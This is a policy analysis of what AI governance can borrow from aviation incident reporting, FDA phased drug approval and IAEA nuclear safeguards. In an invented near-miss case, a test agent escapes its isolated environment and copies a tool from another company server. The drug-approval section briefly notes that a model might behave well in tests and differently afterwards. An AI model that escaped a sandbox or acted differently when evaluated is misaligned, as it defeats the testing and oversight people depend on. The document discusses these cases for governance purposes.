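| What happens after a report | Sharing with trusted parties, publication, audit or regulatory action |

In the fourth dimension, a model with a dangerous capability is a hazard, and its developer creates a hazardous situation by releasing it to the public. In Wei and Heim's example of a near miss, a user generates a political deepfake, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. A harm event would be an attack with a cyberweapon that the model helped create.

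The list helps identify what a proposal has left undecided, even without comparing industries. Wei and Heim applied it to 30 articles on AI incident reporting, and only three discussed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 13 did not specify who would submit reports, who would receive them, or both.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, divides incident reporting into six choices: which events to report, what information to include, who reports, by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Wei and Heim's seven dimensions don't include deadlines or the content of a report. A comparison based on those dimensions can easily miss both, and the deadline in aviation's reporting system matters a good deal.

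Wei and Heim classified 28 entries for their comparison, some of which are different channels into the same system. The entries cover only seven of the nine industries, because reporting in workplaces and hospitals was too decentralised to classify this way. Half are from aviation or pharmaceuticals, while cybersecurity and rail have one each.

### What the comparison found

Wei and Heim's best-known finding is that few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. They attribute this to the two goals requiring opposite designs. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they will not do if the agency might fine them. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals may need two systems.

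The argument is plausible, and the paper cites earlier work on health and aviation reporting to support it. But the paper's table cannot confirm the argument, because it puts each entry under only one goal, with 15 under learning and 13 under accountability. The paper concedes in a footnote that real systems may not divide so neatly. The table lists two US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programmes under learning, even though reports to them can lead to regulatory action.

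It also matters who receives the reports. When companies have a legal duty to report, a regulator usually receives the reports and can act on them. Agencies without regulatory power mostly run systems for learning, and people may trust them more because they cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that make it look bad. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

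The main evidence on near misses is about how common they are. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is at all similar, a reporting system that collects only disasters will miss most of the incidents people could learn from.

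Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. Pesticide incidents, for instance, reach US agencies through farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and others. AI might need something similar because its harms are also spread across many places. But having more channels can make the data difficult to combine, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

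The strongest evidence of an effect comes from Kesari's 2023 study of cybersecurity laws, which Wei and Heim cite. When states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

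These numbers suggest that reporting duties can reduce harm and that careless definitions weaken them, but they don't show why. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, its support factors probably include an attorney general willing to act, and a government that copied the duty without the enforcement might benefit much less.

Most of the other findings rest on weaker evidence. Wei and Heim looked for best or common practices, and a practice can be common because it works, because companies lobbied for it, or because one agency copied another. For example, the fact that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary does not show that a voluntary system collects more near misses than a mandatory one would. They also acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that they did not weigh costs against benefits, and that some other form of governance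 might achieve the same goals better.

Several groups have nevertheless reached similar recommendations. Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory and voluntary reporting plus a channel for the public. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the groups all studied healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be.

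### Aviation's confidential reports

People who propose incident reporting for AI often cite a voluntary aviation reporting system that Wei and Heim call the "gold standard". NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how it began. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

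The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which started in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA designed and runs it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, explains that having NASA handle the raw reports would protect people's anonymity and so bring in more information.

Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. Pilots file most of them. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, of which 6,113 came from pilots. A report then goes through these stages:

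1. The reporter describes what happened on a form with a detachable strip that carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it on with the name attached, crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them.
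3. Expert analysts read the report, and can contact the reporter if something is unclear. In a briefing, NASA (2021) said that two of them read every report within three to five days.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and sends it back without keeping a copy. Staff also delete anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. Other reports go into a public database, research studies or a monthly newsletter.

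The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still hear about the event from someone else, such as a controller. In that case the FAA can find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
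- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

A pilot who drifts from the assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has ten days to file a report. Filing takes a few minutes, and the stamped strip proves that the report was on time. If the FAA learns of the mistake, having filed may allow the pilot to keep flying. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file to get this waiver.

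NASA's non-punitive system therefore depends on the FAA's power to punish. The waiver is worth having because the FAA can otherwise suspend a pilot's certificate, and without that threat pilots would have one less reason to report to NASA. This complicates the finding that learning and accountability belong in separate systems, because aviation separates them but the threat of punishment still gives people a reason to report. The waiver also affects what NASA hears about, since it gives people no extra reason to report a hazard when they have broken no rule.

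It is unclear how much safer ASRS has made flying. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts. NASA says ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to the origins of a collision-avoidance system. This suggests that people used the information, but the evidence comes from NASA's own anniversary newsletter, which also calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Flying became safer for many other reasons over the same 50 years, so the overall accident record doesn't show how much ASRS contributed.

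### Public databases of AI incidents

AI already has several incident collections. One of the most prominent is the AI Incident Database, whose founders modeled it more on public aviation accident databases, such as the NTSB's, than on confidential reports. Professional investigators write the NTSB's records, whereas the AI database uses news stories that members of the public submit and editors review.

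Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They accept the criticism that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid repeating a mistake. The database's editors have tried to fill the gap by asking companies to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have a response. The researchers found the database more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI goes wrong.

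They also mention a crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk in detail because official bodies had investigated the crash as a transport accident and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have no such published investigation.

Other collections have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of them on whether they record how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, came to fail. The AI Incident Database partly records this, through optional labels. The AIAAIC repository, a tracker at MIT and the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories automatically, do not record it explicitly.

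The people who built these databases copied the publicly visible part of aviation's system. They could not copy its investigators, its protected reporters or its regulator with power over licences, which may be much of the reason aviation's records are useful. Public sources also leave out nearly all events that harmed nobody, because such events seldom make the news.

### An invented near miss

The following case is invented. A developer is testing an agent in an environment that should be isolated. Because of a configuration mistake, the agent reaches another of the company's servers, copies a software tool from it and finishes its task. The next morning an engineer sees this in the logs and corrects the configuration. Nobody is harmed, and nobody outside the company knows.

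This is the type of event that ASRS exists to collect. The table fills in the seven dimensions for both.

| Dimension | Aviation (ASRS) | The escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning |
| Submits and receives | Mostly pilots, to NASA | The engineer or the company, to no obvious body |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety or security, depending on the definition |
| Closeness to harm | Hazards and near misses | Near miss, hazardous situation or neither |
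| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a waiver of penalties | Voluntary, with little to waive |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | Removing names may not be enough |
| After the report | Alerts, database, newsletter | Uncertain, since there are few investigators |

Only the goal carries over without difficulty.

The engineer is the closest counterpart to the pilot. But a pilot holds a personal certificate that the FAA can suspend, so the FAA can offer not to suspend it in return for a report. The engineer has no such certificate, and probably worries more about being fired or sued for revealing company secrets. A government agency cannot remove those fears by promising not to punish anyone. It would need a law against retaliation or an agreement with employers. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, but Wei and Heim describe unions as virtually non-existent in the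 AI industry.

The company could report instead, and the FAA has a separate programme for companies that disclose their own violations. But AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and a report about an escaped agent would reveal how they test their models.

It is also unclear who would fill NASA's role for AI. NASA had expertise in aviation, no power over airlines, and funding from the FAA. The closest US candidate may be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body with technical expertise. But Gailmard and colleagues described it in 2025 as underfunded and understaffed, and AI has no equivalent of the FAA to pay for the work.

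Whether the event counts as a near miss depends on the definition. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. When two aircraft almost collide, the harm avoided is obvious. The agent only copied a tool, so an analyst would have to judge what else it could have done with the same access. If the agent had no tendency to do anything harmful, it is hard to say what harm outside circumstances prevented, and analysts might then classify the escape as a hazardous situation.

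Official definitions also differ. The escape might count as an "AI hazard" under the OECD's definition, which covers events that could plausibly lead to harm. It would not count as a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, whose definition requires actual harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI governance, includes explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for official reporting systems. A government could formally meet that criterion and still leave the engineer unsure whether to report.

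The type of incident is just as uncertain. Wei and Heim count an event as a safety incident if the system could harm people or things outside it, and as a security incident if an outsider could exploit a weakness in the system. In this incident, the AI system itself exploited a weakness in the company's network. The distinction matters because publishing a safety hazard helps others avoid it, while publishing a security weakness can help attackers. An AI version of NASA's newsletter would have to hold some reports back until companies had fixed the problem.

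Removing names works well for pilots because many fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so someone in the industry who read about an agent with certain abilities in a certain kind of test environment might guess which company it was. If editors removed enough detail to prevent this, readers might no longer learn much from the report.

The cause would also be hard to understand. A pilot can often explain a mistake, for instance by saying that a chart was confusing. The engineer can say what the agent did, but the reason might lie in its training, its instructions or the design of the test. An investigator would need the logs and perhaps access to the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent" and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. CSET recommends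 an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. That agency might have no reason to look at an event that harmed nobody, although international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses too.

Until such an agency exists, the engineer's report would probably stay inside the company. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report internally, and use the reports to revise their tests and instructions. This would help the company prevent another escape, but a competitor with the same configuration mistake would learn nothing from it. Similarly, the airline whose crew nearly hit the mountain in 1974 had warned its own pilots.

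## What can AI governance take from phased drug approval?

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has tested the medicine on people in stages and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the results. The regulator therefore gets evidence before the medicine is sold, whereas an incident report reaches a regulator after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

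Many people want something similar for AI. In a 2023 US government consultation on AI accountability, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA as an inspiration, according to *Safe before sale* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. But "an FDA for AI", like "an IAEA for AI", names an organisation without specifying which of its procedures to copy. People usually seem to have phased approval in mind.

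### How a drug gets approved

A company begins with laboratory and animal experiments. For every drug that is approved, about 5,000 to 10,000 compounds are dropped during development, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014).

To test a drug on people, a company needs the FDA's permission. According to PPD, a firm that runs trials for drug companies, the application must contain animal toxicity data, results from any earlier human research, plans for the proposed trials, and information about the investigators and the manufacturing. After a 30-day review, the FDA either lets the trials begin or puts them on hold.

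The table combines figures from the FDA and from the MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, a medical reference work.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Animals | Is it safe enough to try on people? | 2 to 6.5 years | Very few |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers | What do different doses do to the body? | 1.5 years | About 70% |
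| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, at what dose, and with what side effects? | 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing drug? | 3.5 years | Perhaps 40 to 60% |
| FDA review | Nobody new | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 0.5 to 1 year | |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | What did the trials miss? | As long as the drug is on sale | |

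Estimates of the pass rates vary. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives historical rates of 40 to 65% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2. Another 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, reports that about 10% of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. The phase 3 figure in the table is inferred from these numbers. If 70% of drugs pass phase 1 and 33% of those pass phase 2, then 23% reach phase 3, and about 43% of those must succeed for 10% of the original drugs to be approved. The same calculation with the cancer review's rates gives roughly 40 to 60% for phase 3.

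Success in one phase is weak evidence of success in the next, because the phases test different things. According to the cancer review, for example, drug candidates discovered with AI have passed phase 1 almost 90% of the time but have done no better than other drugs in phase 2.

Even phase 3 trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It collects reports from doctors, insurers and companies, searches health records for patterns, and often tells the company to run more studies. It has less leverage at this stage because the company already has its approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments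 to further study.

The burden of proof is on the company throughout. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Under an earlier law, from 1906, the government could act only against drugs already on sale. In 1938, Congress required companies to prove safety, after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. In 1962, it added proof of effectiveness, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it.

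### What makes approval work

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to make a company run tests and to veto its product based on the results. Each power strengthens the other. Companies follow the FDA's rules for trials because they need it to accept the results, and those results give the FDA grounds for its decision. Companies also earn most from their newest drugs, so even a very profitable company has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product.

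These incentives depend on several support factors, including a defined product with an intended use. The FDA approves a particular molecule for a particular condition, and patients take the same molecule that the company tested. Researchers can pool results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same drug.

Reviewers also need something to measure. Before a trial starts, the FDA and the company agree on *endpoints*, the outcomes they will use to judge whether the drug has worked. Sometimes they use a substitute that shows up sooner, such as a shrinking tumour in place of longer survival. Harms are measurable too. Doctors know which ones to look for, even though the list of possible harms is in theory endless, and they have decades of data on some, such as liver damage.

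The FDA's control of market entry gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, because a company that cannot market its drug to doctors has almost no way of selling it. Doctors and insurers provide a second check. They can refuse to prescribe or pay for an approved drug that they don't think helps. Insurers also make it hard to sell an unapproved drug in secret, since they pay only for products on their lists.

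Phased approval is expensive to run. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, although that also pays for its work on food, cosmetics and much else. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces many of the consumer-protection rules that apply to AI, had $430 million in 2023. Companies pay a large part of the FDA's budget through fees, which keeps reviews well funded but may give the industry influence over its regulator.

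### Which part of the AI industry would need approval?

In late 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needs its own FDA. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) builds on that discussion. It examines the FDA's functions separately and considers where each might fit in the AI supply chain. It calls the phrase "an FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

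In a simple version of that chain, one company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a product on it, and an employer uses the product to screen job applicants. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval fits the product best. A hiring tool has a stated purpose, so a regulator can ask whether it picks good candidates and whether it discriminates. Approval fits the underlying model much less well, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with it. For the model, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system, and asks at minimum for clear records of how developers built the model and what data they used.

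The applicants in this example did not choose the tool. A patient who distrusts a drug can usually refuse it, but an applicant may not know that an AI system has rejected them. So the second check that doctors provide is missing where it might help most. The employer who buys the hiring tool has no duty to the applicant similar to a doctor's duty to a patient.

The group also thought that AI policy pays too little attention to whether products work. The FDA can accept serious side effects in a drug for a deadly disease because it has evidence of the drug's benefit. The makers of general-purpose models seldom make specific claims that anyone could test, so a regulator can identify a model's dangers but has no definite benefit to weigh them against.

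These conclusions are expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by running an approval scheme for AI. They come from a discussion in which the group did not always agree, as the AI Now Institute acknowledged in an earlier memo.

Stein and Dunlop are more favourable. They interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature, using the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, its highest-risk category, as their main model. They conclude that general-purpose models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous. They want regulators to approve such models before they go on the market, and to separately approve applications in high-risk areas. They also recommend outside audits, advance notice of large training runs, and a power to make companies restrict or retire a harmful model.

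Stein and Dunlop recognise some limits to this approach. Compliance could be so expensive that only the largest companies could afford it. Regulators would depend on the industry for expertise, as the FDA sometimes does. The FDA mostly judges devices in narrow settings, so its methods could miss unexpected abilities in a general-purpose model. Stein and Dunlop do not try to show that the FDA's approach is the best one for AI.

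The main disagreement is over whether regulators should approve general-purpose models. Stein and Dunlop want approval at that stage because one flaw in a model can pass into thousands of products, which makes it the most obvious point at which risks can spread. The AI Now Institute doubts that a regulator could make a sound decision at that stage. Both can be right, because a regulator doesn't need a full list of harms to check for a few severe ones, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. But a model that passed those checks would not be "safe" in the sense that a drug is safe for its approved use, and companies that built products on it would still have to test them.

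### Where frontier AI fits poorly

Carpenter and Ezell examine the conditions for approval regulation and find problems with most of them. Some of these problems concern the product, because after a developer finishes a model, other people can train it further or connect it to tools that let it do new things. A regulator has to decide when the result counts as a new model that needs its own approval. Reviewing every change would be far too much work, but if the regulator reviews only the original, it may never see some of the most dangerous versions.

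An unapproved drug is also fairly harmless while it sits on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it straight away, so regulating only at the point of sale may be too late. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for operating the data centres. That would be a bit like requiring a licence to invent a drug, which goes further than the American system.

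Testing is harder still. Drug trials rely on large samples and well-defined harms. Nobody knows how likely some AI dangers are, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. AI developers use *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Before 2008, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers can likewise test only for dangers they have imagined. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

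The regulator would also have trouble seeing what companies do. AI companies test their models mostly in private, whereas drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, universities and statisticians. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that AI developers face nothing close to that level of supervision. Companies that rent out computing power can notice training runs as large as those for frontier models, which helps somewhat. But a developer could move to a country with weaker rules, and a model released there could still do harm elsewhere.

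Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this makes approval impossible. European countries used to have weaker drug rules than the United States, but they later moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. Good tests and a cooperative profession developed alongside the FDA over most of a century. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the AI Now Institute's project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

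This is a serious reply to the objection that AI lacks the support factors. Regulation helped produce some of those factors, and a regulator that demanded evidence about hiring tools might well get better methods for testing them. The reply works less well for catastrophic risks, because researchers can't collect a sample of catastrophes the way they can study thousands of patients to learn about liver damage. The history is also discouraging in one respect, since Congress strengthened the FDA mostly after people had died.

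### From drug trials to staged release

AI developers can release a model in stages, starting with their own staff and a few outside testers. These stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, and a regulator could attach conditions to each one.

| Drug approval | Possible counterpart for AI | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | Tests inside the company | The developer records results before outsiders use the model | A stored drug does nothing, but thieves can copy a model and an agent can escape from a test |
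| Permission to test on people | A test plan filed with a regulator | The regulator can stop a badly planned test | Trial volunteers accept the risk, while a model can harm people who never agreed to anything |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen expert testers | Early mistakes affect few people | There is no "dose" to raise gradually |
| Phase 2 | Several hundred customers with a stated task | Evidence about whether the model does the task | Most general-purpose models have no single task |
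| Phase 3 | A larger, monitored release | More users reveal rarer faults | Vetted customers don't behave like criminals |
| FDA decision | Decision on general release | The developer has to make the case | The model may change the following week |
| Monitoring | Incident reports, new tests, withdrawal | Records can reveal what the tests missed | Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded |

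Staged exposure transfers fairly well to AI. Its value comes from learning about a product while few people have access to it, and that does not require AI to resemble a drug. However, the stages would have to be much shorter, because Phases 1 to 3 take about seven years in total and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then.

Phase 3 trials work because their patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. A preview for trusted companies instead selects users who are unlikely to misuse the model, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence about what happens once criminals have access. It could reveal accidental failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. To test for deliberate misuse, the developer would need skilled testers to play the attacker, but their results would not show how often misuse would occur in the way that a drug trial shows how often side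 effects occur.

The burden of proof can also move to developers, but only if the regulator specifies what they must prove. "Show that the model is safe" is too vague to be an endpoint. "Show that skilled testers with two weeks of access could not get the model to break into a test network" comes closer, although it covers only one of many dangers and someone still has to choose the time limit. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, objects to requiring developers to prove a model safe before release at all. It also argues that such a rule would face a legal problem that drug approval does not, because AI models generate speech and US courts rarely let the government block speech in advance.

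Documentation requirements are the easiest part of phased drug approval to apply to AI. The AI Now Institute says they would be a large improvement on current practice even without an approval scheme, because investigators could use the records later. The requirements also do not depend on a fixed product or a complete list of harms. However, they would cost small companies proportionally more, and trade secrets would limit what a regulator could publish.

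### The US arrangements of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", Just Security reports. In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over worries that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

On 2 June he signed another version, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It tells officials to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The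 order describes this framework as voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The word "voluntary" soon became doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly completed the framework, but they did not publish it.

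Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He used the same description in Lawfare in October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that, by October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not one of the administration's opponents on the left, also says that the order was really establishing an involuntary preapproval regime.

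If that is right, the United States has something like the FDA's veto but lacks most of what makes that veto useful. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, a regulator requires tests and bases its decision on them. The order requires no tests from developers. Instead, the government measures the cyber capabilities, and only those, of models that companies choose to submit. A model would not become "covered" because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

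The benchmark is still the part of the order that most resembles drug approval. Just Security's assessment calls it a sturdy foundation for reviewing models because it can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It gives officials an endpoint, which most proposals for an "FDA for AI" lack. But the benchmark is classified, and under the order developers receive its results only "as appropriate". A drug company agrees on endpoints with the FDA before a trial and can design the trial to meet them, whereas an AI developer may not know what score would delay its model or how to improve that score.

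The legal basis is also weak. The order cites no statute that would allow mandatory preclearance, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without one. The government used export controls to force a withdrawal, but only after Anthropic had released Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration may have been punishing a company it had been feuding with. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate, but no one can tell from the published rules. The FDA, by contrast, has to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs.

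Secret criteria also make good relations with the administration more valuable, because AI companies do not know which results count. Drug companies try to please the FDA too, and its opinion of them can affect how quickly it approves a product, but they also need good trial results. The James Madison Institute warns that any government standing between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech. That objection also applies to public approval rules, though companies can more easily challenge a demand in court when a law specifies what the regulator may ask for.

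Trusted partners are a poor substitute for doctors and insurers. They are customers that the government helps to select, with no duty to the public and no power to stop a general release. Early access does let them find and fix weaknesses in their own software, a sensible purpose that drug trials do not have.

GPT-5.6 went through a form of staged exposure. The report that the government had cleared it came twelve days after its limited preview and about a month before officials finished the framework. The FDA has to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but nobody has published the question officials had to answer about GPT-5.6 or what result would have led them to refuse clearance.

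## What can AI governance take from nuclear safeguards?

Drug regulators decide whether a product may reach the market, whereas nuclear safeguards apply to materials already in use. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody takes uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to make weapons. The agency also promotes civilian nuclear technology, sets safety standards and runs laboratories, so people who call for "an IAEA for AI" may have any of these functions in mind.

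### The proposal for an agency

The idea of an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spread quickly in 2023. Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?* that the AI ethics expert Rumman Chowdhury called in *Wired* in April for global oversight of AI, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported a body like the IAEA. Altman named the agency as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate that May.

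Hatz found that academic writers keep raising the same objections:

- The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.
- Software is harder to monitor than material that people can weigh.
- AI develops faster than institutions can respond.
- Private companies lead the work.
- States don't agree about the danger, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon does.

Some of these points are weaker than they seem. Many nuclear power stations are private too, and the IAEA checks them by having governments impose duties on the operators. The point about Hiroshima is also doubtful. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear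 authority took more than a decade to build. Backovsky and Bryson answer the point about software by noting that computing needs chips, buildings and energy, which are all physical.

The speed of AI development is a harder problem. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the inspection procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also point to a staffing problem, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

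Backovsky and Bryson think the IAEA's independence is a more useful lesson than its safeguards. In 2003 its director general told the UN Security Council that its inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States. But a government that rejects a new agency could still borrow the inspectors' methods.

### From a declaration to an inspection

The first safeguards covered only research reactors, and they expanded during the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each of these states signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* based on a common template. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the process:

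1. The state declares its nuclear facilities and hands over their designs, which inspectors check for hidden rooms and exits.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the state reports them to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch someone who has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch someone who has taken a little from many.
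4. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material between visits. If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this *containment and surveillance*.
5. If the figures disagree, the IAEA asks the state to explain. It can repeat the measurements or request more access, and it can report serious cases to the Security Council.

The inspections' quantity goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Their timeliness goal is to detect the loss before anyone could finish a weapon, which usually means inspecting every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection. Critics say a bomb could need only an eighth to a half of the official quantities, and that modern plants can enrich uranium faster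 than the inspection schedule assumes.

### A small error at a large plant

The main calculation in nuclear accounting is the *material balance*. For one area of a plant over a set period, it is:

**unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

A hypothetical plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 290 kg.

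200 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 290 = 10 kg

Ten kilograms is more than a significant quantity, so enough material for a bomb might be missing. The gap might also be measurement error, because all four figures are measurements of material that is partly in liquids and powders. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected standard deviation of 1% for the balance at this type of plant. For the 8,000 kg that the plant handled, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error alone could easily produce a gap of 10 kg, and it could also hide a real loss of that size.

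If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 130 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

If the plant calculated its balance every month instead, it would handle about 670 kg each time, and the standard deviation would fall to just under 7 kg. A sudden large theft would be easier to detect, but a thief could still take a kilogram at a time. The glossary calls this *protracted diversion* and lists hiding a theft in the measurement error as one method of concealment. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s and better instruments may reduce it, but a plant this large would need an error below 0.1% to bring the standard deviation of its annual balance under 8 kg.

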